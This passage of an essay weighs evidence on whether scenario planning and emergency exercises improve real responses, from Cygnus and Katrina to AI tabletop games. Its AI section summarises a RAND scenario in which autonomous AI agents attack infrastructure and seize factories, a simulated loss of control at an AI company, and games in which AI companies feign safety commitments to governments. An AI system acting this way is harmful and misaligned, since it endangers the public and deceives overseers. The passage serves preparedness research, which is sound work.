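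Simple training may prevent much of the damage. In *Better forecasting*, Collins describes a forecasting tournament in which some participants spent less than an hour a year learning to develop scenarios, and others spent the same learning to reason with probabilities. The scenario training included checking that the probabilities of all the options added up to 100 per cent. Collins considers the programme a rare case in which teaching people about their biases improved their decisions. In *A Better Crystal Ball* (2021), Scoblic and Tetlock recommend using scenarios alongside forecasts, as Convergence Analysis does.

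### Changing course

The experiments on confidence and choice measured what people thought soon after an exercise. *Overcoming strategic persistence* (Healey and Hodgkinson, 2024) came closer to measuring a later response. Participants played a business simulation over several rounds and had to change strategy to succeed. Those who had imagined different futures for the industry were more likely to believe in a new strategy, and therefore more likely to switch to the winning one.

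The exercise helped less when players had done very well with their old strategy. That is discouraging for AI companies, because a successful company has the most reason to keep releasing models as before. Players in a laboratory also have no investors or colleagues who would lose from a change in strategy, whereas a manager convinced that a release should stop might still find it hard to tell the sales department.

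These experiments are evidence that scenarios can change people's judgment and, in Healey and Hodgkinson's case, their later choices in a game. None of the experiments followed participants until a real event tested what they had learned.

### Do firms that plan do better?

Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis compared whole firms and found in 2001 that those using scenario planning grew faster and had higher profits and returns on capital. Phadnis and colleagues object that the causation could run the other way, because strong firms may be more likely to plan.

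The effect could be large. For example, 50 strong firms might earn 12 per cent on their capital and 50 weak ones 4 per cent. If 40 of the strong firms can afford scenario planners but only 10 of the weak ones can, the firms that plan will earn 10.4 per cent on average and the others 5.6 per cent, even if the planning is useless.

René Rohrbeck and Menes Etingue Kum tried to deal with this by assessing how well firms prepared for the future in 2008 and comparing their performance in 2015. The better-prepared firms did better. This improves on a single snapshot because profits in 2015 cannot have caused preparation in 2008. But firms that were well managed in 2008 may have stayed well managed. Preparation for the future also includes more than scenarios, such as watching for new technologies, so the study can't isolate what scenarios contributed.

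Case studies give some idea of why the same method works in one organisation and fails in another. *Scenario planning interventions in organizations* compares a successful project with a failed one and emphasises strategic inertia, in which managers prop up a failing strategy, put off a difficult choice or leave it to someone else. It also finds that interviews before a project can help predict whether an organisation will be receptive. This is useful for consultants, but it makes success stories harder to interpret, because if scenarios work mainly in organisations that are ready to change, some of those organisations would have changed without them.

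Heavy use of scenarios may even do harm. MacKay (2012) studied top management teams that look far ahead but respond badly to immediate problems, including one team that used scenarios extensively. Good business conditions can hide this weakness for years. In an AI company, directors might spend most of a meeting on superintelligence and leave too little time for last week's security incident.

### Shell and the 1973 oil shock

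Shell is the most famous success story. Its scenarios are usually said to have prepared it for the oil crisis that began in 1973, when prices roughly quadrupled within a few months. Phadnis and colleagues say Shell's success in that crisis brought scenario planning to other companies' attention. Their source is Wack, the main witness, who ran the scenarios and so had the most reason to see them as a success.

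Shell's planners seem to have warned of a sharp rise in oil prices before it happened. It is much less clear that the warning changed what the company did. Wack admitted that most of Shell's critical decision centres were not acting on the scenarios in the months after he presented them. Refineries and tankers also take years to plan and build, so a change of mind in 1972 could have had little effect on the equipment Shell owned when prices rose.

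The scenarios may have helped more afterwards, because managers who had already discussed expensive oil might have realised sooner that it would last and cancelled projects that no longer made sense. To show this, a historian would need to compare Shell's decisions in 1974 with those of a similar oil company that had not used scenarios. But Shell could also have done better because of where it got its oil or how much freedom its local managers had.

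Smaller success stories have the same problem. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* describes a credit union whose only corporate sponsor was the energy company Enron. Its managers considered futures in which they could not rely on Enron for growth and took steps to depend on it less. Enron collapsed in 2001, and the credit union survived. The story fits the case for rehearsal, since the managers held an exercise and changed their plans before a real shock. But they did not have to foresee fraud at Enron, and even without scenarios, a sensible manager might have worried about relying on a single sponsor.

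People also choose which stories about scenario planning to tell. Phadnis and colleagues cite a survey in which 38 per cent of Fortune 1000 companies reported using scenario planning by 1981. If those 380 companies wrote three scenarios each, they produced 1,140 scenarios, and a few were bound to resemble later events. *Towards a (Pragmatic) Science of Strategic Intervention* calls such success stories extremely weak scientific evidence and recommends studying the failures carefully.

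### Scenarios as paperwork

The same gap between scenarios and decisions appears in the introduction to a 2026 special issue of California Management Review on scenario planning, written by Chermack and colleagues, including Schoemaker and Phadnis. They remain enthusiastic about the method, citing its "proven advantages", but in the same sentence describe it as somewhat elusive to define and measure. They call for better ways to judge the quality of scenarios and to measure their effect on how people think.

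One article in the issue, by Belinda Wade and colleagues, examines what happens when firms use scenarios because regulators or investors expect them to. It covers the public climate reports of 24 large Australian companies in six industries. Many of the companies treated scenario planning as box-ticking, and most said little about how they had built their scenarios or used them in their strategy. Only some could point to definite changes in investments, business models or risk management. The companies also chose their own temperature assumptions, so they could pick futures that made them look good.

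Public reports may understate the effect, since companies do not like to publish their strategies. Even so, a law requiring AI companies to consider scenarios of dangerous capability could easily produce the same sort of document. Wade and colleagues suggest six questions for managers to settle, including how the scenarios will feed into decisions. If an AI company had to name a decision before the exercise, such as whether to release its next model to the public, an auditor could at least check a year later whether the scenarios had affected that decision.

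## Whether exercises improve the response to the real event

Few institutions have rehearsed an emergency and then faced a similar one soon afterwards. These cases are the best test of the fourth premise, that what people gain from an exercise lasts and carries over to a different event, and of the fifth, that they then respond better than they would have without the exercise.

### The Manchester Arena bombing

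On 22 May 2017 a suicide bomber killed 22 people as they left a concert at the Manchester Arena. Another 116 needed hospital treatment. Two months earlier, the region's health services had held two exercises on very similar attacks.

Exercise Elsa, on 22 March, was a tabletop exercise for 108 people, mainly commanders, with about 400 fictional casualties. Exercise Socrates, a week later, simulated in real time a suicide bombing and a gun attack at Manchester airport with 187 casualties. The ambulance service sent hospitals details of the patients so that staff could practise deciding whom to treat first. Both tested a new plan that set in advance how many casualties each hospital would take.

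Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020), in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises in the response to a mass casualty terrorist incident*, surveyed health staff who had responded to three attacks in Britain in 2017. Of the 86 who replied, 79 had worked on the Manchester bombing and 36 had taken part in a recent exercise. They also interviewed 21 of the Manchester staff.

The two groups differed significantly on only one of the survey's main measures. People who had taken part in exercises rated how well their own training had prepared them at 3.61 on average, compared with 3.06 among the others. With 18 comparisons, about one should look significant by chance, but chance would produce a difference this large only about once in a thousand comparisons. The groups gave almost the same scores for their own performance (4.06 and 3.94) and for their organisation's command and coordination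 (4.33 and 4.30). About nine in ten people in each group said their role had been clear.

The study claims "strong objective evidence" that the exercises improved the response, but all its data are opinions, and the two groups had similar opinions of how well they had performed.

The exercises may still have helped. Both groups worked in the same hospitals on the same night, and some interviewees said that colleagues who had missed the exercises relied on those who had attended. If a consultant who has practised tells one who hasn't where to send the next patient, both will do well and the survey will show no difference between them. If the exercises led to a better plan, that would also help both groups, and the survey would not show the benefit.

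The interviews give more reason to think the exercises helped. One interviewee said that managers would not have used the new distribution plan that night without the confidence they had gained from Socrates. Because they used it, the ambulance service did not have to ring each hospital to ask how many patients it could take. Another interviewee had learned during the exercise to keep operating theatre space free for head injuries, and was certain that this had changed which patients went to surgery. Staff had also fixed some simple problems with the blood supply before the attack.

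Participants found the real-time exercise more useful than the discussion. Of the 28 respondents who attended Socrates, 24 said it had made a difference to their ability to respond, compared with 5 of the 13 who attended Elsa. The samples are small, and Elsa was mainly for commanders, who may have had less to gain from practising their own part.

Many interviewees thought it mattered that the exercises were recent. One panicked for the first few minutes, then found the card listing the actions for their role and set up the control room as in training, but was unsure whether they would have done so six months after the exercise. The study could not test whether a longer gap would have mattered, because everyone had practised at about the same time. The repairs to the blood supply would presumably have outlasted anyone's memory of the exercise.

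People who valued the exercises may have been more willing to answer a survey about them, and respondents answered three to seven months after the bombing. No junior doctors took part. Three of the five researchers worked in Public Health England's emergency response department at the time of the exercises, although they did not help run them.

The hospitals were only one part of the response, and Sir John Saunders, who chaired the public inquiry into the bombing, found serious failures at the Arena itself. Fire crews took more than two hours to arrive, partly because the fire service could not get reliable information from an overloaded police control room. A joint exercise in 2016 had already exposed poor communication between the police and the other emergency services, but the police had not fixed the problem.

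### Hurricane Pam and Hurricane Katrina

In July 2004 about 300 officials met in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, to plan for Hurricane Pam, a fictional storm that pushed water over the levees around New Orleans. FEMA, the federal disaster agency, paid for the exercise. In the scenario, more than a million people had to leave their homes and about 60,000 died.

Hurricane Katrina reached Louisiana thirteen months later, on 29 August 2005, and flooded about four-fifths of New Orleans. The exercise matched the real event about as closely as one could reasonably expect, though the scenario was wrong in some respects. Floodwalls collapsed during Katrina, whereas in the exercise water only flowed over them. Katrina killed more than a thousand people, far fewer than the fictional storm, partly because more residents left in time than the planners had assumed.

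The Hurricane Pam exercise seems to have helped officials recognise the danger. In a FEMA briefing two days before Katrina arrived, officials compared the storm with the exercise scenario and concluded that the real storm would be worse. Rescuers also followed part of the draft plan by taking people by boat and helicopter to the nearest dry ground. Buses were then supposed to take them to shelters. The planners had estimated how many buses they would need, but nobody had arranged to supply them, and many people waited for days in the heat.

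The Senate committee report *Hurricane Katrina: A Nation Still Unprepared* (2006) found that, a few months before the storm, Louisiana's transport department had accepted responsibility for evacuating people who had no way to leave, but had then done nothing to prepare. FEMA had postponed a follow-up workshop because it lacked money for travel.

Officials had known about the lack of buses for a year when the storm came, but they had not obtained any. In fairness to the exercise, they had not yet finished their plan, and the rescue might have gone even worse without Pam.

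### Exercise Cygnus and Covid-19

In October 2016, more than three years before Covid-19 reached Britain, over 950 people from central and local government, the health service and prisons took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of an influenza pandemic. It included four fictional meetings of COBR, the government's emergency committee. The scenario began in the seventh week of a pandemic that affected up to half the population and caused between 200,000 and 400,000 extra deaths.

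*Module 1* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, describes what followed Cygnus. The exercise produced 22 detailed lessons and the conclusion that Britain's plans and capability were "not sufficient" for a severe pandemic. When a committee of ministers discussed pandemic influenza the following February, nobody mentioned that conclusion. The committee did ask for a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board to improve preparations, and officials promised to finish this work by early 2018.

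The ministers' committee never met again. The board lost staff to planning for a possible no-deal Brexit and did not meet for a year from November 2018. In June 2020, work on 14 of the 22 lessons was still incomplete. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the inquiry he had believed that "essentially everything was in hand" because a board existed to deal with it.

Some of the follow-up to Cygnus was useful. Officials had drafted an emergency bill, which became the basis of the Coronavirus Act in March 2020. But they had not finished planning for extra social care capacity, although Cygnus had raised the question of how care services would cope if hospitals moved patients into them. In March and April 2020, hospitals in England discharged about 25,000 people to care homes, many without a test. The number of infections this caused is still disputed.

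Carrying out all 22 lessons would not have been enough, because Cygnus was about influenza. Hallett concludes that Britain "prepared for the wrong pandemic". The exercise also started in the seventh week, so it skipped the period when a government might still stop or slow an outbreak. Before 2020, none of the UK's four governments had practised mass testing, mass contact tracing or a lockdown. The government largely abandoned its 2011 influenza strategy as soon as it faced a real pandemic.

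The health department had also run a smaller exercise about a coronavirus, Exercise Alice, in February 2016. The scenario began with three patients who had MERS and grew to 50 cases with about 650 possible contacts. South Korea had quarantined about 17,000 people during a MERS outbreak the year before, and the participants asked how it had managed that outbreak. Their twelve actions included writing a paper on the South Korean experience and comparing the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation.

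The department did not assign the actions to anyone, and these two were never completed. The Local Government Association, which represents the councils that would have had to help people in isolation, did not learn of the exercise until 2022.

South Korea expanded its hospital isolation capacity and laboratory network after MERS, and in January 2020 it quickly identified and isolated cases of Covid-19. This is some evidence that learning from a smaller event of the same kind helps, but South Korea had been through a real outbreak, not an exercise. A minister who has seen hospitals close can more easily defend spending on laboratories than one who has read a report of an exercise. The two countries also differed in many other ways that affected how the virus spread.

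Ministers gave the inquiry one example of preparation that carried over to an unrelated emergency. Oliver Dowden, a Cabinet Office minister at the time, said that planning for a no-deal Brexit had made the government "match fit" for Covid-19. The government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff it could redeploy, and had learned more about where the country's medicines came from. If he is right, preparing for one crisis can help with a very different one, at least when it leaves behind staff and supplies. But this planning had also taken people away from pandemic work, and Dowden had an interest in defending that choice.

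The inquiry's second report, from November 2025, covers decisions during the pandemic. It describes February 2020 as a lost month and the government's response as too little, too late. According to modelling it cites, locking down a week earlier, on 16 March, would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by about 23,000, or nearly half. In its reply, the UK Government (2026) acknowledged a failure to respond quickly enough.

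That figure is an estimate of the harm the delay caused, and it depends on the modellers' assumptions about how people would behave. It doesn't measure how many lives a better exercise would have saved. An exercise on the first weeks could have made ministers argue about a lockdown before they needed one, but they might still have waited.

### Exercise Pegasus

Hallett still thinks exercises are worth their cost and wants a national one at least every three years. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* also call for a public report within three months of each exercise and an action plan within six.

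The government held Exercise Pegasus on three days in September and October 2025. According to the ministerial statement published by Parallel Parliament (2025), the scenario began with a new enterovirus on a fictional island. The three days covered the disease's emergence, attempts to contain it, and efforts to limit the damage. Pegasus therefore included the early decisions that Cygnus had left out, and did not use influenza.

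The MJ's *Pandemic pandemonium* reports on a tabletop exercise, Solaris, that helped prepare for Pegasus. Feedback from 17 of the local groups that coordinate emergency services included criticism of inconsistent guidance and a lack of resources. The inquiry had made similar criticisms of the arrangements in place before Covid-19.

The UK Government used early findings from Pegasus in its *Pandemic preparedness strategy*, which replaced the influenza strategy in March 2026. The announcement, *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published*, promises services for large-scale testing and contact tracing, and a draft bill for a range of diseases instead of one. This follow-up was faster than the follow-up to Cygnus, but Pegasus was not the only cause, because most of these measures also respond to Covid-19.

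The full report on Pegasus is due in winter 2026, more than a year after the exercise's third day. The government can argue that the exercise did not end that day, since it planned a further phase on recovery for summer 2026, as a minister told the Lords (Westminster Brief, *Exercise Pegasus 2025*). The health minister Merron (2025) says in *Pandemic Preparedness* that the lessons will apply to a range of diseases, but no pandemic has tested that. Outsiders can now follow the government's promises more easily, because the Cabinet Office's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations* (2025) links to a public dashboard on their progress.

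### War games on Vietnam

In 1964 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff ran two war games, SIGMA I-64 in April and SIGMA II-64 in September, to explore what would happen if the United States bombed North Vietnam. Officials played the governments involved, and a control team decided the results of their moves. In both games North Vietnam kept fighting despite the bombing and sent more forces south, and the American side was drawn into a larger war.

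The players in September included McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser, and Curtis LeMay, the head of the air force. Six months later, the United States began regular bombing of North Vietnam and landed its first combat troops in the South. H. R. McMaster's history *Dereliction of Duty* (1997) describes how little the games influenced the people planning the war.

The results were easy to dismiss because the control team had made them up. LeMay thought heavier bombing would have worked, and a game could not prove him wrong. The umpires of the 1932 fleet exercise had similarly relied on their own estimates of the damage. President Johnson had not played in either game, and he expected to be badly hurt politically if South Vietnam fell. His advisers saw in the games what might go wrong with bombing, but the games did not produce an alternative he was willing to accept.

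SIGMA is also famous because its predictions turned out to be right. Hardly anyone remembers the Pentagon's other Cold War games that predicted disasters that never happened.

### A cyber exercise and a new command

In June 1997 the Joint Chiefs held an unannounced exercise called Eligible Receiver to see how the Department of Defense would respond to an attack on its computer networks. A team from the National Security Agency played the attackers and got into military systems. The exercise also showed that no one was responsible for defending the department's networks as a whole.

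Real intruders broke into military computers in February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq. Some officials suspected the Iraqi government, but the intruders turned out to be two Californian teenagers and an Israeli who advised them. In *Dark Territory* (2016), the journalist Fred Kaplan recounts a meeting during the intrusions at which John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, asked who was in charge, and nobody could tell him. The department still had not settled that question eight months after the exercise.

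The Department of Defense created a joint task force for network defence that December. The task force was a forerunner of US Cyber Command, which the department set up more than a decade later. The real break-in must have contributed a good deal to this reorganisation, though people often credit the exercise. Most likely, Eligible Receiver showed officials the weaknesses, and the break-in gave them a reason to act. If so, an exercise can help even when the institution ignores it at first, provided the next real event does little damage, unlike the hurricane that hit New Orleans.

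The reorganisation improved how authority was assigned, but it is not direct evidence that the department handled later attacks better. That would be difficult to find out because the attacks and the technology were also changing.

### What the reviews measure

Researchers often judge training by four levels Donald Kirkpatrick proposed: whether participants liked it, what they learned, whether they later behaved differently, and whether the results improved. Only the last two concern a response to a real event, and research on emergency exercises is mostly about the first two.

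Williams, Nocera and Casteel (2008) reviewed this research in *The effectiveness of disaster training for health care workers* and found too little evidence to tell whether a given kind of training improved even knowledge and skills. In a 2017 review, published before their Manchester study, Skryabina and colleagues found many reports of benefits immediately after exercises but little about real incidents. They say this is because major incidents are rare and unpredictable.

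Many studies therefore ask participants how confident they feel, or count the problems found during an exercise. Both measures can be misleading. A nurse may feel more confident because she knows the plan better, or because the exercise was too easy. A long list of problems can mean that the exercise was thorough, or that nobody fixed the problems found last time. Skryabina and colleagues note that the same lessons keep coming up after both exercises and real incidents.

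There is better evidence for emergencies that happen often. In about one birth in a hundred, the baby's shoulder gets stuck after the head has come out, and staff have only minutes to free it. Southmead Hospital in Bristol made all its maternity staff practise this on a mannequin. *Improving neonatal outcome through practical shoulder dystocia training* (Draycott et al., 2008) compared the years before and after the training. The proportion of these babies injured at birth fell from 9.3 per cent (30 of 324) to 2.3 per cent (6 of 262).

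The study had no comparison group over the same period, so other changes at the hospital may explain some of the fall in injuries. But it counted injuries instead of asking staff how they felt, and its result is probably the most convincing one here. However, it concerns an emergency in which the right response is already known and hardly varies, while someone deciding whether to withdraw an AI model with an unfamiliar skill has no such response to practise.

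### Fantasy documents

The sociologist Lee Clarke has a harsher explanation for why exercises and plans so often change nothing. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), he calls some plans "fantasy documents" because they cover emergencies so large or unfamiliar that nobody knows how to deal with them. They mainly persuade the public, regulators and often the planners themselves that the danger is under control.

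One of his cases is the oil industry's plan for a large spill in Prince William Sound, Alaska. The company responsible for the first response had promised to get equipment to a spill within about five hours. When the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in March 1989, the barge that was supposed to carry the equipment was out of service for repairs, and help took more than twice as long to arrive. Even if it had arrived on time, the equipment could have recovered only a small part of a spill that size.

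Clarke also explains that planners make such plans look reasonable by treating the unfamiliar event as a bigger version of a familiar one. American officials, for example, based their plans to evacuate cities before a nuclear war partly on how people had left before hurricanes. The comparison leaves out most of what makes nuclear war different. Britain's reliance on influenza plans was a much less extreme example, because influenza and Covid-19 have a lot in common.

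He doesn't claim that all planning is like this. Plans based on repeated experience of similar events can work well, as the births in Bristol suggest. He also doesn't think the planners are necessarily lying. They may believe in the plan, which makes it more dangerous, because people who think they are prepared stop looking for other protection.

Supporters of exercises reply that when a lesson is not implemented, the failure is in the follow-up. Cygnus showed that Britain was not ready, so it would be strange to blame the exercise because ministers and officials did not act on its findings. Hallett roughly agrees. She thinks that governments focused too much on holding exercises and writing reports and too little on what happened next, but that the remedy is to act on the findings.

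The reply is right about Cygnus, but it doesn't help someone deciding whether to pay for the next exercise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an exercise costs £2 million and finds problems that would be worth £10 million to fix, after repair costs. If the institution fixes everything, it gains £8 million overall. If it fixes only 15 per cent by value, the fixes are worth £1.5 million and it loses £500,000 overall. An institution with a poor record of follow-up should expect the second result unless it changes something else first.

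The kind of work left unfinished may help show which explanation is right. If follow-up fails simply because people are busy, the unfinished work should be a fairly random mixture. If Clarke is right, institutions should finish the items that produce documents and leave the ones that require new staff or equipment. The record after Cygnus looks more like Clarke's prediction, since officials completed a draft bill but not the extra capacity in health and social care. But documents are also cheaper and quicker to produce than hospital beds, so a busy but sincere department would leave much the same record.

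Hancock's testimony supports Clarke more directly. The existence of a board reassured him, although the board was behind schedule and understaffed. Without Cygnus and the board, he might have asked more questions.

### What separates the cases

The table compares the exercises on how closely the scenario matched the event, who took part, how much time passed between the exercise and the event, and what the institution had done about the findings by the time of the event.

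| Exercise and event | Closeness | Level | Gap | Follow-up before the event | Later response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsa and Socrates, Manchester bombing | Very close | Hospital staff and commanders | 2 months | Simple faults fixed, new plan tested | Staff reported clear benefits |
| Hurricane Pam, Katrina | Very close | Federal, state and local officials | 13 months | Plan unfinished, no buses arranged | Danger recognised, evacuation failed |
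| Alice, Covid-19 | Related virus, much smaller outbreak | Health officials | 4 years | Actions assigned to nobody | No clear benefit |
| Cygnus, Covid-19 | Different virus, later stage | Central and local government | 3 years | Most lessons incomplete | Draft law used, early decisions late |
| SIGMA, Vietnam | Close | Senior advisers, not the president | 6 months | Little or none | Bombing went ahead |
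| Eligible Receiver, 1998 break-in | Close | Military staff and commands | 8 months | Responsibility still unclear | Same confusion, then a reorganisation |

A scenario close to the real event was not enough to ensure a good response. The Hurricane Pam exercise resembled Hurricane Katrina more closely than most exercises resemble real events, and officials still had no buses for the evacuation. A recent exercise was not enough either, since the United States began bombing North Vietnam only six months after the second SIGMA game.

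Differences in follow-up after the exercises fit the results better. The Manchester hospitals, which fixed faults and had a plan they were ready to use, report the clearest benefits. The only part of Cygnus that obviously helped in 2020 was a draft bill that officials had finished. After Eligible Receiver, the department still had not put anyone in charge when the next incident happened.

But follow-up was also easier in some places than others. A hospital's blood service can change its own procedures within a few weeks, whereas expanding social care requires money from other ministers' budgets and calling off a war requires a president's decision. The hospital staff could largely act on their lessons themselves, while most people in the other exercises depended on someone who had not taken part or had other priorities. Kimmel had the same difficulty with his patrol aircraft, and practice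 did not remove it.

Six cases are too few to separate the effects of these conditions. Manchester had a close scenario, a short gap, participants who could act and quick follow-up, and any one of these might explain most of its success. It is also the only case where the main evidence comes from people who took part and thought it went well. The evidence for the others comes largely from inquiries and histories that looked for failures. If inquiries had spent years on the Manchester hospitals and researchers had surveyed the rescuers in New Orleans, the contrast might be smaller.

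This evidence supports the fourth premise fairly well for people who practise a known task shortly before they need it. The support is weak for senior officials who face something unfamiliar years later, unless the exercise has led to a lasting change such as a law, a stockpile or a named person with authority. The fifth premise has hardly been tested. The birth study comes closest to testing it, but none of the larger cases can be compared with a similar institution that faced the same event without the exercise.

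A government could get better evidence without waiting for a disaster by randomly choosing half of its agencies to hold an exercise this year and having the rest hold it next year. Before the second group's exercise, the government could give all the agencies the same unannounced drills on a different kind of emergency. Observers who don't know which agencies have practised would time how long each takes to reach a decision and carry it out. Some drills should turn out to be false alarms, because otherwise an agency that has merely learned to react to everything would get the best score.

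## Exercises about advanced AI

Nobody seems to have run a trial like that for AI emergencies. There have been many tabletop exercises, but most lasted a couple of hours and produced little except notes on what the players said. According to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*, one RAND research centre alone has run hundreds.

### The Day After method

RAND developed its method for these games after the Cold War. *"The Day After..." Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) applied it to the spread of nuclear weapons, and RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* later applied it to attacks on information systems. The early games were partly opinion surveys. RAND put many groups through the same crisis and learned which policies people in Washington would probably argue for if it happened.

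The AI version takes two hours, and players don't need to prepare. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, one of a series of RAND reports with that title, describe how it runs:

1. Roles: ten to sixteen players usually act as the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president on national security. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, who chairs the meeting. Someone playing the Treasury secretary argues for the Treasury's interests but doesn't have to imitate a real secretary.
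2. Crisis: an expert briefs the players on an emergency 12 to 18 months in the future. They assume that everything else is much as it is today.
3. Decisions: the players ask questions, discuss what they want to achieve and recommend a course of action to the president.
4. New information: the story jumps forward, for example by a week, and usually gets worse. After a second briefing, the players decide again.
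5. Looking back: the facilitator asks what they now think of their first decisions. In some games the players also "backcast", which means working out what someone should have done before the crisis to prevent it or limit the damage.

Notetakers record the discussion. RAND's analysts then list the questions the players' decisions depended on, and the capabilities and written plans, or playbooks, the players wished they had.

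### An invented game

Suppose a ministry holds a game about a dangerous cyber capability. The players are a minister, the head of the national cyber agency, the water regulator, and the chief executive and head of security of an AI company.

The game starts at four o'clock on a Friday, when the company calls the agency to report that its newest, unreleased model can break into control software that many waterworks use. The company has repeated the test, but nobody outside the company has checked the result, and 200 employees can use the model. In the first hour, the company must decide whether to cut off those employees, and the agency must decide whom to tell. The players discover that the official on duty has no power to ask the company for anything and no list of people in other departments who are allowed to hear about the finding.

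By Saturday afternoon, government testers have confirmed the result, and the software's maker says a fix will take three weeks. The minister can keep quiet until the fix is ready or warn every waterworks now, though the warning would probably leak to attackers. It would be better to discreetly warn only the waterworks that use the software, but the regulator doesn't know which ones do. The minister and the agency head also each think the other has the final say.

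A week after the first call, another company publishes a model with much the same skill that anyone can download, so restricting access to the original model now offers little protection. Two waterworks report that their controls are behaving strangely. One of them only has a broken sensor, but the players don't know that when they decide whether waterworks should disconnect their computers and operate by hand, which several no longer have enough trained staff to do.

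The players then work backwards from these gaps:

| Time | Gap | Possible preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 1 | The duty official can't ask for limits on the model or tell other departments | An agreement with the company and a list of contacts |
| Day 1 | Nobody knows which waterworks are exposed or who decides on a warning | A register of control software and a named decision maker |
| Week 1 | Too few people can run the waterworks by hand | Regular practice and money for extra shifts |

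An official could write the contact list in an afternoon. The register might take a year, and practising manual operation costs money every year. The ministry would probably finish the list and leave much of the rest undone, judging by what happened after Exercise Cygnus.

### Working out what is happening

In the real games, players often spent much of their time trying to work out what kind of crisis they were in. RAND ran its Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months from spring 2025. It begins when a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack and are spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories.

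Smith and colleagues found that the players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. Players who suspected China considered the attack an act of war and wanted to pre-empt a Chinese move elsewhere, for example against Taiwan. If players blamed terrorists, they wanted China in an international coalition, and if they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. A government that mobilised against China on the first day would find it very hard to ask for its help a week later.

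The players therefore looked for steps that would make sense whoever was behind the attack. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots. Once they knew the attacker was an AI, their ideas ranged from cutting off one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Some players wanted civilians to destroy machines that might be dangerous, while others thought civilians would wreck equipment the country needed.

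A similar problem slowed players in the seven Societal Warfare games that RAND ran between June 2025 and April 2026. The players included former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers. In the scenario, China spreads propaganda that exploits Americans' anger about AI safety and jobs lost to AI, then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on the games describes how players struggled to tell protest, foreign influence and sabotage apart in time to respond. Players also worried that state and local officials would face the campaign first without knowing whom to contact in the federal government.

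In three table-top exercises, senior European officials had trouble deciding whether they were in a crisis. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) describe the exercises in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*. RAND Europe developed them with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian AI research institute, and they took place in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model whose developer had government backing, for large-scale cyberattacks. The officials had no agreed threshold for a national emergency, so they debated what they were facing instead of responding to it.

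They were also reluctant to act against a company their own government had funded, since this would mean admitting a mistake and damaging a national asset. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model that anyone could download, with few safeguards. The government then lost the leverage it had in the first turn, when it could at least pressure one developer.

All these players had noticed that something was wrong but couldn't agree on what it meant. An agreed threshold would have helped the Europeans much more than the Robot Insurgency players, who already knew they had an emergency and still needed to know who had caused it.

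### Depending on the company

The European officials had no independent way to assess FlowGPT, so they relied on its developer to tell them how dangerous it was. They wanted technical experts of their own and suggested using public funding and government contracts to get more information out of developers.

Players faced the same difficulty in RAND's Two Moonshots scenario. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of it. American intelligence first reports that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within a year. A leading American company then announces that it has crossed a threshold it considers AGI and asks the government for support. Players had to judge both claims with no good way to check either.

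The players' advice largely followed what they already feared. Those most worried about falling behind China wanted to speed up American development or slow China's. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an agreement with China. Since they had all heard the same briefing, a better one would probably not have made them agree.

RAND has also used the method for biological and economic crises. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten exercises with 119 participants in which the accidental release of an AI-generated virus causes a pandemic. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on economic and societal impacts covers 26 games played from April 2025 to May 2026 by people from government, business and civil society. The players mostly discussed lost jobs and falling tax revenue, but RAND again recommends giving governments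 the ability to test advanced models themselves.

In 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held two tabletop exercises with companies on how they and governments should share information about security incidents that involve AI. In the second, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure tried out a draft playbook, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. This was more useful than asking players what plan they would like, because it gave people who might have to follow the plan a chance to find its faults. But the exercises dealt with security incidents, so we can learn less from them about how officials would respond to a surprising test result before anything had gone wrong.

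Players in other games often conclude that no plan exists. In April 2025, a simulation in Washington gave participants ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) quotes one of them, Peter Huang, as saying there was "nothing in place—no plan, no manual". He also doubted that anyone could write a plan to cover every such contingency. He may be right on both points, but a participant wouldn't necessarily know about a secret government plan.

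Officials and politicians have taken part in similar exercises. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* is based on a full-day exercise co-hosted in spring 2025 by Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet. *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes members of Congress choosing responses to simulated Chinese attacks on American infrastructure.

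### Races between companies and countries

Other games begin before the crisis and let the players cause it. In Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and technology companies that are racing to build extremely powerful AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games and almost 200 hours of play between September 2020 and July 2024.

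Companies in the game typically raced each other, and often stressed safety to governments while giving it a low priority internally. Governments were slow and mostly reacted to what had already happened. Teams stole each other's models or technical secrets in most games, and even when they agreed to slow down, they had trouble trusting each other. Games that ended well almost always involved cooperation between rivals.

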